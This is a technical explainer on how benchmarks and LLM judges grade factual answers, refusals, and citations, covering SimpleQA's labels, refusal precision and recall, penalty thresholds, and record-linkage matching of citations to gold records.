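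In the 15 remaining cases, the judge seems to have wanted more explicit proof than the annotators did. A passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, but the judge did not accept this as refuting the claim that the film was horror. Four other claims came from satirical or fabricated news sites. The annotators considered them refuted, while the judge objected that the evidence did not address the event itself. In other cases, the judge failed to take a simple step, such as dividing two stated counts to check a percentage. This reading is tentative because Claude proposed the categories after the fact and nobody validated them independently.

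Pavlíček and colleagues also gave ten models identical evidence for the same 293 claims. Annotators had labeled 215 of these claims supported or refuted. After the checking rules were applied, each model withheld a verdict on between 17 and 82 of those 215. On 26 claims, at least seven of the ten models withheld a verdict. The researchers did not check whether the evidence was complete, so some of the withheld verdicts may have been justified.

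The results do not contradict Xu's, although both studies drew on AVeriTeC. A judge can choose a side too readily when the evidence is mixed and also be too reluctant to draw an inference when it is not. Making the judge more cautious in every case would reduce the first error but increase the second.

Pavlíček and colleagues call the choice of standard "a question of label policy". For a benchmark score, the judge should apply the policy behind the labels, because otherwise the score measures something else. Its instructions therefore need to state that policy, including which inferences it may draw. But the annotators' labels do not always follow their own policy. As the Shakira example showed, FEVER's guidelines did not let one nationality rule out another. A film can likewise be both science fiction and horror, so the judge's cautious verdict on *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* follows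 the guidelines more closely than the label does.

TAC's old rule against supplying missing facts from outside knowledge is a reasonable guide to which inferences a judge should make. Dividing two numbers in the evidence adds no fact, so a judge should do it. Ruling out horror because a film is science fiction requires a premise that the passage does not contain. The satirical stories are harder to judge. Human fact-checkers commonly treat a satirical origin as enough to refute a claim, and a benchmark that follows this practice should include it in its rules. Where the rules leave a case open and careful people disagree, as Xu's two reviewers did, a single human label is not enough to call the judge wrong. A benchmark can report those claims separately to show how much of a score depends on them.

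## From 2024: telling refusals from wrong answers

Some judges seldom choose a "conflicting evidence" verdict, and the models they grade similarly often answer when they do not know. A test that counts only right answers encourages guessing, because "I don't know" and a wrong guess both score zero. Since 2024, several widely used tests have given refusals their own label. The judge then has to recognise a refusal, which can be difficult because models hedge, list several candidates or explain at length why a fact is hard to find.

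### SimpleQA's three labels

OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024 with 4,326 questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the SimpleQA grader, a ChatGPT model that returns one of three labels. The examples below come from OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024). The question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst.

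| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole recorded answer and contradicts none of it | "Wout Weghorst" |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the recorded answer, even with a hedge | Weghorst, and perhaps van Dijk too |
| Not attempted | Leaves out some or all of the recorded answer but contradicts none of it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

The label depends on whether the response contradicts the record, not on how confident it sounds. The grader's instructions use the names of Barack Obama's daughters as an example. "Malia and Sasha" is correct even with a note that the answer needs double-checking, while a tentative suggestion that Obama has a child named James is incorrect. "Malia" with an admission of not knowing the other name counts as not attempted, but "Malia" alone is incorrect because it presents one name as the complete list.

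Wei's team read 300 of the grader's decisions, 100 for each label, and disagreed with two. The grader made more errors in another check, in which a person answered 1,000 of the questions to test the reference records. It marked 56 of those answers incorrect, 15 of them wrongly. Those 15 are less than 2 percent of all the answers, but the rate may be higher for models, which tend to write longer and vaguer answers than people do.

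### The F-score and the incentive to guess

Wei and colleagues summarise the labels in two percentages. "Overall correct" is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and "correct given attempted" is the share of its attempts that were correct. The F-score combines them with the formula TAC used for precision and recall.

Haas and colleagues kept these measures for SimpleQA Verified. Claude Opus 4 attempted 355 of their 1,000 questions and answered 192 correctly, which is 19.2 percent overall and 54.1 percent of its attempts:

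F = (2 × 0.192 × 0.541) / (0.192 + 0.541) = 0.283

The table shows this result, as a percentage, beside those of two other models from 2025. Newer models have since replaced all three.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct given attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 |
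| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 28.7 | 28.2 |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same F-score, but Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers, which matters to anyone who has to act on them.

The F-score also rewards some guesses that are probably wrong. It can be written in terms of the numbers of correct answers (c), incorrect answers (i) and questions not attempted (n):

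F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Replacing a refusal with a guess adds 1 to the denominator whether or not the guess is right, and adds 2 to the numerator if it is. If D is the old denominator and p is the chance of being right, the guess raises the expected score when

(2c + 2p) / (D + 1) > 2c / D, which simplifies to p > c / D = F / 2.

Wei and colleagues warn that guessing always raises the expected score when the model's confidence is at least 50 percent. Under the formula, guessing usually helps at lower confidence too, and the threshold is lower for weaker models. For Claude Opus 4, any guess with more than a 14 percent chance of being right would have raised the expected score.

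### Repairing the grader's weak spots

To find responses that were hard for the original grader to classify, Haas and colleagues collected answers from several models and graded each one ten times at a temperature of 2.0, a setting that makes a language model's output highly random. They then read the responses whose grades varied most and found four recurring patterns.

| Pattern | Question | Recorded answer | Response |
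|---|---|---|---|
| Added detail | Who was governor of Assam from February to May 1949? | Sri Prakasa | Sri Prakasa, who in fact served until May 1950 |
| Approximate number | How many stars per hour could the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon classify by 1913? | 200 | Three a minute, or 180 an hour |
| Information said to be missing | What is the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán, born in 1988? | Juan Pablo Guzmán Perdomo | No such player found in the major databases; the name may be slightly different |
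| Soft refusal | How many years did Burt work in the Optics and Design department in the series *Severance*? | 7 | The show gives no exact number, only that it was a long time |

For the first two patterns, the grades varied between correct and incorrect, and for the other two, they varied over whether the model had attempted an answer. This method finds only cases where the grader's ten grades differ, so nobody would have read a case where it made the same mistake all ten times.

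The original instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the recorded answer, so the tolerance depended on how the record's writer had rounded it. If the record gave "120k", both 115k and 124k were correct. If it gave 2,111,578 visitors to Edinburgh Castle, a response of 2,111,532 was incorrect because it was off by 46.

The explicit ranges described in the first section replaced this rule. The castle record now accepts any number from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. But the ranges can also be stricter than the old rule. In the revised instructions, the example of 120k has a range of 118k to 122k, which excludes two answers that the old version accepted. Cannon's 180 stars would probably still fail, because the margin for quantities of that size is usually 1 percent.

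**Hedged answers.** The revised grader marks only the part of a response that directly answers the question and ignores other detail unless it contradicts the record, which settles the Assam case. The grader also now requires a response to settle on one candidate. Under the original instructions, an open list such as "Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie" was incorrect, but under the new ones it counts as not attempted. A model that lists its guesses gets no credit under either version, but its error rate looks lower under the new one.

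The new instructions include more examples of responses that avoid the question. "Barack Obama does not have any children" is graded incorrect because it denies a recorded fact. A response saying that no information about the number of children could be found is graded "not attempted" because it only reports a failed search. TREC's NIL responses did not distinguish between these two meanings.

Some wrong numbers could still escape being graded incorrect if the model adds the word "around". When the record gives 120k, "100k" is graded incorrect, but "around 100k" is graded not attempted.

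### When refusing is the right response

Every SimpleQA question has a recorded answer, so a refusal never earns credit. Other tests include questions that cannot be answered from the record, and a refusal is the only right response to these.

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Record contains an answer | Right or wrong, depending on the answer | False refusal |
| Record contains no answer | Invented answer | Correct refusal |

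A judge cannot tell a correct refusal from a false one unless it knows whether the question has an answer. *Composition Collapse* (2026), a study of whether models can combine facts they know, counts "insufficient evidence" as correct if the answer is unknowable and as incorrect otherwise.

Questions can lack an answer for different reasons, which affects what a good refusal looks like. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, distinguish three:

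- A formal rule makes an answer impossible, as with the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined.
- An answer could exist, but the supplied evidence does not settle it.
- The question assumes something false.

In the last case the model should reject the assumption, and "I don't know" would be a poor response. *RefusalBench* (2025) therefore sorts refusals by reason and counts a refusal as correct only if its reason matches the record.

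A model that gives a false refusal may be unable to answer correctly, or it may be able to but decline anyway. To separate these cases, *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) repeats the refused questions and forces the model to answer. If the forced answer is wrong, the first refusal avoided an error.

### Precision and recall for refusals

In *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) tested both rows of the table with 17,223 questions about 700 drug labels, the official documents that describe prescription drugs in the United States. The labels contain answers to 13,288 of the questions. The team made the other 3,935 by inserting into each a medical term that appears nowhere in the drug's label, such as a biomarker to monitor that the label never mentions. The model receives the whole label and should reply "NOT_ANSWERABLE" when the label does not contain the answer.

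*Refusal recall* is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refuses. *Refusal precision* is the share of its refusals that are for unanswerable questions. The table shows the refusal rates behind these measures for three of the ten models. "Multi-hop" questions require facts from two sections of the label.

| Model | Refused, factual questions | Refused, multi-hop questions | Refused, unanswerable questions (recall) | Refusal F1 |
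|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.3% | 17.9% | 97.8% | 0.796 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.1% | 17.4% | 77.4% | 0.731 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.7% | 36.6% | 98.7% | 0.701 |

GPT-5.2 almost never invented an answer, but it refused about 3,290 questions that have an answer in the labels, as well as about 3,880 that do not, so the precision of its refusals was about 3,880 / 7,170, or 0.54. Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false refusals of the ten models but answered 22.6 percent of the unanswerable questions. The small Llama model had the best F1, although it answered fewer questions correctly than either of the other two.

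Many of the false refusals probably happened because the models failed to find the relevant passage. The average label is more than 7,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and all the models answered far more accurately when the researchers supplied only the relevant passages.

Precision also depends on the mix of questions. If half the questions had been unanswerable, the same refusal rates would have given GPT-5.2 a precision of about 0.80. A benchmark should therefore publish the refusal rate for each type of question, as Xiong and colleagues do. Readers also need to check how a paper defines precision and recall. The appendix to *FDARxBench* links invented answers to low precision and excessive refusals to low recall, the reverse of the definitions above.

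High recall on this test may not carry over to ordinary use. A question about a term the label never mentions is easier to recognise as unanswerable than one the label partly answers. Xiong's team also acknowledges that its templates may miss much of the variety of real unanswerable questions.

### Refusals that do not match the expected words

A program can detect refusals reliably if the model uses an agreed marker. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* instructs models to write "UNANSWERED" inside a tag and searches for that exact text. It then sends the remaining responses to SimpleQA's grader, which catches refusals that lack the marker.

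Comparing words works badly without a marker. In *GEMS-RAG*, Azad, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested question-answering systems on the US manual of road signs and signals. The manual does not answer 30 of their 150 questions, such as what percentage reduction in crashes a stop sign guarantees. The recorded answer to these is a stock sentence saying that the manual does not specify the information.

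GPT-5.6 graded 1,050 responses, and a program separately compared their wording with the recorded answers. The program reported something missing in 216 responses that GPT-5.6 had given full credit. Most of these were valid refusals worded differently from the record. Another program found no citations in 20 responses with a full citation score. All 20 were responses to unanswerable questions, for which there may be no passage to cite.

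Neither program affected the scores, but a benchmark that relied on these programs would have marked down many sound refusals. Azad and colleagues caution that these checks do not show that GPT-5.6's own grades were right. Claude Fable 5 reviewed the grades, but it had also written the answers.

Searching for typical refusal phrases can fail too. When Du and Hu gave models impossible mathematics and programming questions, essentially no responses consisted only of a refusal, though some recognised the problem. A response can also point out that information is missing and then answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) uses a language model to judge separately whether a response noticed the missing information and whether it abstained. The model's judgements matched human labels 95.67 percent of the time for the first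 and 96.33 percent for the second.

### What each label is worth

After the judge assigns the labels, the benchmark has to give each one a value. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a four-value scheme for systems that look up documents before answering.

| Label | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Right, with nothing invented | 1 |
| Acceptable | Useful, with minor errors | 0.5 |
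| Missing | "I don't know", an empty reply or a request for clarification | 0 |
| Incorrect | Wrong or irrelevant | −1 |

The average value is the system's *truthfulness*. Human graders labelled 62.6 percent of the answers from Microsoft's Copilot Pro perfect, 11.7 percent acceptable and 17.9 percent incorrect, so its truthfulness was 62.6 + 11.7/2 − 17.9, or about 50.6 percent. The automatic graders merge "perfect" and "acceptable" into one label worth 1. With the same human labels, that change alone would raise Copilot Pro's score to 56.4 percent.

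Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a conclusion. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo search results and structured data, its accuracy rose from 33.5 to 43.6 percent. But its truthfulness score, which penalizes wrong answers, fell from 20.0 to 13.4 because wrong answers rose from 13.5 to 30.1 percent. Right answers made up only about 38 percent of the net increase in answers.

That was too few to be worthwhile under these values, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. A model with a chance p of being right expects to earn

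p − c(1 − p)

from answering. This is greater than zero, the value of a refusal, when

p > c / (1 + c).

CRAG's penalty of 1 therefore makes answering worthwhile only above 50 percent confidence.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A test that also grades evidence must set a score for "weak" answers, which are right but lack good evidence. If a weak answer earns w instead of 1, the threshold becomes c / (w + c). With w at 0.5 and c at 1, a model that cannot support its answer should give it only if it is more than two-thirds sure.

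A lenient judge lowers the confidence threshold above which answering scores better than refusing. Suppose the penalty is 1 and the judge accepts one wrong answer in ten. A wrong answer then loses 0.8 points on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1), and the threshold is 44 percent. False matches therefore encourage guessing as well as inflating scores.

### Telling the model what a guess costs

A model can follow the threshold only if it is told the penalty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating both in the question, as some school examinations do. It argues that when a test leaves the penalty unstated, no single model can be best at every threshold unless it is always right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The first row of the table above shows this scheme, under which a guess never scores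 lower than a refusal.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, chose that row. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page (2026), its prompt has told models since August 2026 that wrong answers carry no penalty and that "This is a guessing game, not a test". Epoch AI chose this wording after trying nine versions on twelve models.

With the earlier prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 percent of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 percent, compared with 2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new prompt cut the average refusal rate from 15 percent to under 1 percent across the models that Epoch AI retested. Epoch AI reports plain accuracy instead of the F-score.

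This makes sense for comparing how much models know, because a model that declines 82 percent of the questions cannot score above 18 percent, whatever it knows. But the result no longer shows whether a model can recognise what it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions that penalises bad guesses, gives the opposite instruction. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) quotes its prompt, which tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The same model could behave quite differently on the two tests, so its error rates on them are not comparable.

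Developers also use these values as rewards in training. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), TruthRL trains a model with a penalty of 1, and Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. Each model therefore has a fixed threshold, whatever the user needs. The paper's own method trains a model to follow a threshold that can vary. In any such training, a judge that marked valid refusals as wrong answers would teach the model to guess.

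## From 2025: matching citations to records field by field

A benchmark that gives less credit to a right answer with a bad source must identify the source the response cites. Comparing the citation with the gold record as strings seldom works, because citations of the same paper can differ in punctuation, abbreviate authors' names or omit the journal. Language models also write convincing citations of papers that do not exist. Several recent benchmarks therefore compare the title, authors, year and other fields one at a time. Statisticians developed this method, called *record linkage*, decades earlier to find entries about the same person in separate files.

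### The steps of an identity check

1. Extract the citation from the response and divide it into fields.
2. Normalise the fields by writing them in one consistent form, such as lower case for titles and surname plus initial for authors.
3. Find candidate records. These come from the gold record or, if the benchmark accepts any genuine source, from a catalogue or a web search.
4. Compare the citation with each candidate, field by field.
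5. Decide whether they describe the same source.

Normalisation can change a score a great deal. Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked gpt-4.1-mini to reconstruct 30 entries from the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*. The reference text separates groups of words with semicolons, and a program that compared whole groups gave the noun lists an F1 of 0.022. Splitting the groups into single terms raised the F1 to 0.154 for the same responses.

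The search for candidates can fail too. When Fan and colleagues' judge wrongly rejected a legal citation, the most common reason was that its web search had returned too little evidence. In one case, the judge found a 2003 court opinion online but could not confirm the citation's volume and page, which were correct, so a better comparison rule would not have helped.

### Adding up agreement and disagreement

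Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter gave record linkage its standard mathematical form in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). Their model needs two probabilities for each field:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same thing.
- *u* is the chance that it agrees when they describe different things.

A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the score. A field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the two records match. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

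| Field | m | u | If it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| First author's surname | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Year | 0.80 | 0.10 | +3.0 | −2.2 |

The year has the lowest m because a preprint and its published version often carry different dates. It also has the highest u because many unrelated papers appear in the same year, so agreement on the year is weak evidence of a match.

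The next table compares five citations with the record for the SimpleQA paper, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, by J. Wei and others (2024). In this example, a score of 10 or more counts as a match, a score below 0 as a non-match, and anything in between as uncertain.

| Citation | Title | Author | Year | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024 | +9.9 | +6.5 | +3.0 | 19.4 | Match |
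| The same, dated 2025 | +9.9 | +6.5 | −2.2 | 14.2 | Match |
| The same title and year, by "Smith" | +9.9 | −3.3 | +3.0 | 9.6 | Unsure |
| Wei, *Long-form factuality in large language models*, 2024 | −4.3 | +6.5 | +3.0 | 5.2 | Unsure |
| Smith, *A history of volcanoes*, 2019 | −4.3 | −3.3 | −2.2 | −9.8 | Non-match |

The fourth citation refers to a different, real paper whose first author is also a J. Wei. Under Fellegi and Sunter's scheme, a person reviews the uncertain cases and would notice this. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for chosen limits on false matches and false misses, their rule leaves the fewest cases to review.

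The model can also give more weight to rare values. If 2 percent of unrelated papers have a first author called Wang, agreement on that name adds log₂(0.90/0.02), or 5.5. If only one in 100,000 has a first author called Vrandečić, agreement adds 16.5.

Citations written by language models fit this matching model imperfectly. Adding the scores assumes that, given whether two works are the same, agreement on one field is independent of agreement on the others, but papers by one team often share both an author and a year. The usual estimates of m and u also come from files in which people made ordinary mistakes. A language model can attach an invented title to a real author and a plausible year, so agreement on author and year is weaker evidence that the cited paper exists.

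### When one wrong detail is enough

A high score identifies the work a citation refers to, but the citation can still contain errors. For example, the SimpleQA citation dated 2025 clearly refers to the SimpleQA paper, but the date is wrong. Benchmarks differ on whether such a citation should pass.

Fan and colleagues instruct the judge to check every detail that a legal citation gives, including the volume, page, court and year, and to reject the citation over a single conflict. The citation may omit details as long as it still identifies one source. The judge must not correct a typing error, even if the intended source is obvious. If the reference fails, the claim counts as a hallucination, even if the intended source supports it.

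This rule catches small fabrications but also produces false misses. For a 1992 physics article, the judge rejected a citation to pages 637–644 because its sources gave 637–645. The human annotators accepted the citation.

Such cases were rare in the human checks. On references to research papers, the judge agreed with the annotators 97.0 percent of the time, more often than the two annotators agreed with each other (93.5 percent). One annotator sometimes overlooked a field that the other had checked, and they also differed over citations that gave only an author and a year. For legal citations, another annotator reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94 percent of those about the reference. The annotator saw the judge's decisions first, which may have raised that figure.

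Under this strict rule, web search cut the share of claims with a failed reference in answers to research questions from 28.1 to 6.4 percent for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, and from 38.6 to 7.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest overall hallucination rate of the configurations tested, but it was still 30.2 percent, largely because the sources it cited were often real but did not support its claims.

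### Different strictness for different fields

For *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected genuine and fake citations to test programs that check references. At least two of the researchers reviewed each citation. They labelled it fake if no such work exists or if an essential field, such as the title, authors, venue or identifier, was wrong. They treated missing page numbers and differences in formatting or capitalization as harmless.

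The team also built its own checker, in which Gemini 3 Flash compares each citation with search results. The instructions set a different standard for each field:

- Every word of an academic title must match, apart from differences in case, punctuation, spacing and hyphens.
- Authors can appear in any order, with initials or "et al.".
- The year can differ by up to two if a preprint was later published.

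The table shows how this checker and four general-purpose models did on citations from real manuscripts, 467 of them fake and 2,889 genuine.

| Checker | Fake citations accepted (false matches) | Genuine citations rejected (false misses) |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues' system | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.8% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.6% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2% | 10.6% |

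The specialised system made far fewer errors of both kinds. But genuine citations outnumbered fakes by about six to one, so a quarter of the citations it flagged (149 of 593) were genuine. An editor could use it to choose which references to look up, but a flag doesn't prove that the author invented the reference.

The general-purpose models behaved very differently on a second set, which contained 3,586 genuine citations and 2,500 fakes made by altering real ones. GPT-5.2 rejected none of the genuine citations, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 94 percent of them. Shi and colleagues noticed that such models do not reliably search even when told to, which may explain some of this instability.

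The specialised system's published instructions to Gemini omit the citation's identifier, so that step cannot catch an invented identifier. The system also accepts a new citation without a search if it closely resembles one already verified. To measure resemblance, it converts each citation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity must exceed 0.92. A fake that changes one word of a verified title might pass, although the full comparison would reject it. The test may also be easier than real use, because the researchers discarded citations whose labels they could not agree on.

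### Accepting a citation inside a longer one

American lawyers cite a case by volume, series and page, so "466 U.S. 668" means page 668 of volume 466 of the *United States Reports*. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) asked 21 models, without search, to name the cases that a real court opinion had cited. It used GPT-4o-mini to compare each response with the opinion's list, and told it to accept a citation that contains, or is contained in, a recorded one.

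The first row below is the benchmark's own example of a match. The other two rows illustrate how the rule could fail, but the benchmark does not report these errors.

| Recorded citation | Citation in the response | Same case? | Containment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strickland v. Washington, 466 U.S. 668 (1984) | 466 U.S. 668 | Yes | Match |
| 410 U.S. 113 | 410 U.S. 1 | No | Match (false match) |
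| 135 S. Ct. 1609 | 575 U.S. 348 | Yes | No match (false miss) |

In the second row, the two citations point to different pages of one volume, but "410 U.S. 113" begins with the characters "410 U.S. 1". A program that followed the rule literally would match them, though GPT-4o-mini might not. Comparing the volume, series and page separately would prevent this false match. In the third row, the two citations have no numbers in common because two series of law reports printed the same Supreme Court decision. A grader would need a list of equivalent citations to avoid this false miss.

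The rule also ignores the case name, so a response that attached the wrong name to "466 U.S. 668" would get credit here but fail under Fan and colleagues' rule.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 score of only 6.8 out of 100. False matches can only have raised that score, but other matching errors might have lowered it. A real and relevant case counts as wrong if the opinion did not cite it, so a low score does not mean that the models invented most of their citations.

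Three reviewers checked about 2,100 of the benchmark's questions and records and approved about 90 percent. Their objections were mostly to repetitive wording. They also examined a sample of unmatched citations to separate invented cases from real ones. Neither check tested GPT-4o-mini's matching decisions.

### Setting a threshold for similar words

Some fields need a comparison looser than exact matching but stricter than containment. Boudourides credits a value only if it belongs to the same record, appears in the same field, and is equivalent to the recorded value. A philosopher's year of birth therefore cannot match the same philosopher's year of death or another philosopher's year of birth.

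The *Thesaurus* test required identical terms. Two other tests, on philosophers and on scientific publications, count values as equivalent if enough of their words overlap:

philosophers: shared words ÷ number of words in the longer value ≥ 0.6

publications: shared words ÷ number of different words in the two values together ≥ 0.6

The test on philosophers also accepts a value that contains the other.

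The model gave Kuno Fischer's birth date as 1824-04-22, while the record has 1824-07-23. Each date is split at the hyphens into three parts, and only the year matches. The overlap is 1/3, so the answer fails. An answer of 1824-07-22 would match two parts, score 0.67 and pass, even though the day is wrong.

Titles can produce false matches too. The titles of the two papers by a J. Wei in the earlier example share six of their nine distinct words, counting "short-form" and "long-form" as two words each. Their overlap is 6/9, or 0.67, so the publications test would match the two papers. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would separate them but would also reject some citations that shorten a genuine title.

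Boudourides reran the comparisons with different thresholds. The table shows F1 for four fields at the chosen threshold, a looser one, and the strictest one.

| Field | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of a publication | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Philosopher's date of birth | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Main concepts of a publication | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

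The model usually gave 1 January of the right year as a publication's date. At a threshold of 0.4, the right year was enough for a match. This is fair if the question asks only for the year, in which case stricter thresholds produce false misses. But if the question asks for the full date, most of the credit above 0.10 comes from false matches. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide how precise an answer the question requires before choosing a threshold.

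For some fields, loosening the matching rule does not help. The model supplied DOIs for 12 of the 50 publications, and all were wrong. Eight did not resolve and four led to other works, so partial credit for similar characters would make no sense. The model also had to list papers that cite each publication. It named 53, compared with 638 in the record, and none matched at the 0.6 threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 or 0.4 produced one to three matches, all between different papers on similar topics.

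The main results for philosophers were also poor. Depending on the field, 40 to 90 percent of the model's values appeared in neither Wikidata nor DBpedia, two public databases. These databases can have gaps, so not every unmatched value is false. The study tests its rules by varying the thresholds and does not compare the matches with human verdicts.

Fellegi and Sunter's middle category can avoid the choice between the two kinds of error in borderline cases, but these benchmarks make little use of it. Fan and colleagues fail an ambiguous citation, and the other rules return only a match or a non-match. Sending citations with an overlap between, say, 0.5 and 0.8 to a person would catch the confusion between the two Wei papers, but it would require more human work.

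### Matching quoted passages

If a response quotes its source, the judge can compare the quotation as well. Imran and Solanky use a program that looks for the quotation's exact words in the paper's text. Text extracted from a PDF often contains hyphens from line breaks, stray spaces inside words, joined letters and curly quotation marks, so the program first normalises both the quotation and the paper's text. If it still finds no match, it removes all the spaces and tries again, so that a genuine quotation can match even if the extracted text reads "signifi cant".

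The program also runs a narrower test of whether each quotation matches a passage stored in the gold record. For Claude Opus 4.7, 81 percent of quotations appeared somewhere in the paper, but only 57 percent matched a stored passage. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 79 and 78 percent. The Opus 4.7 quotations that appeared in the paper but matched no stored passage may include irrelevant ones as well as good ones that the record lacks.

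Exact matching rarely credits an invented quotation, but it rejects a faithful quotation with one changed word. The models did worse on questions that required evidence from several sections, and the share of their quotations found in the paper ranged from 44 to 82 percent. The team spot-checked individual records but did not have independent annotators validate the matcher.

Exact matching doesn't suit systems that summarise their evidence before answering. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several such systems with ones that return original text. It contains 2,099 questions about 860 works by five modern Chinese writers, each with the quotations needed to answer it. These writers often return to the same themes, so many passages seem relevant but don't establish the answer.

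A language model, Qwen3.5, compares the evidence a system found with the record in two ways. *Evidence recall* is the share of stored quotations whose main facts appear in that evidence. *Evidence precision* is the share of the system's passages that directly support a stored quotation or claim. A passage that only discusses the same theme does not count as support.

| System | How it organises the texts | Evidence recall | Evidence precision |
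|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Wiki | Pages on each theme | 88.7% | 15.7% |
| HippoRAG2 | A network of linked facts | 88.3% | 2.1% |
| Mem0 | Short stored memories | 65.4% | 20.2% |

Systems with higher recall gave better answers (correlation 0.96), while precision had a weak negative correlation with answer quality. Missing evidence therefore seems to have harmed answers more than extra passages did, at least for the model that wrote the answers in the main test.

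Wu and colleagues also checked the matcher against people, who agreed with 91.2 percent of its decisions about recall and 88.4 percent of those about precision. So few passages counted as support that a matcher that rejected them all would reach about 80 percent agreement or more on precision, if the sample had the same share of supporting passages. The 88.4 percent figure also does not show how many passages on the right theme the matcher wrongly accepted, which is the most important error to avoid in this benchmark.

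## From 2025: judges that override the record, and records that are wrong

The grading methods described so far assume that the judge follows the record and that the record is right, but either assumption can fail. A language model often has its own answer to the question it is grading, and that answer can influence its verdict. A judge that does follow the record will repeat any errors in it.

### Judges that cannot answer the question themselves

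Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a judge can grade answers to questions that it gets wrong itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers. One question describes telephones leased for two years at a total cost of $21,000 and asks how the lease affects the accounts after nine months. The reference answer is an expense of $7,875. Without it, a judge must do the accounting itself to tell that $3,000, the amount paid by then, is wrong.

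The team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Six models each answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Experts gave each response three labels, counting it as incorrect if any part was wrong. The team set aside the 14 percent of responses without a clear majority verdict. Five of the models then acted as judges. The table shows Cohen's kappa between three of these judges and the experts.

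| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Judge's own answer as the reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

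Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly. A human-written reference removed most of this weakness. Given such a reference, the small Qwen model agreed with the experts more closely than GPT-4o did without one. Newer models could answer many of these questions, but researchers now test them on harder ones, so the problem probably remains.

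The reference has to be correct, but a person does not have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges had an overall kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o answers that people had checked. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately falsified.

Judges without a reference are often too lenient. Kranti and Vajjala found this in experiments covering three languages (*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, 2026). Adding the reference to the prompt changed up to 85 percent of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human labels. One likely reason is that most responses look good when there is nothing to compare them with. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve judges rated pairs of preferred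 and rejected responses. They often gave the preferred responses more than 8 out of 10, but they scored the rejected ones only slightly lower.

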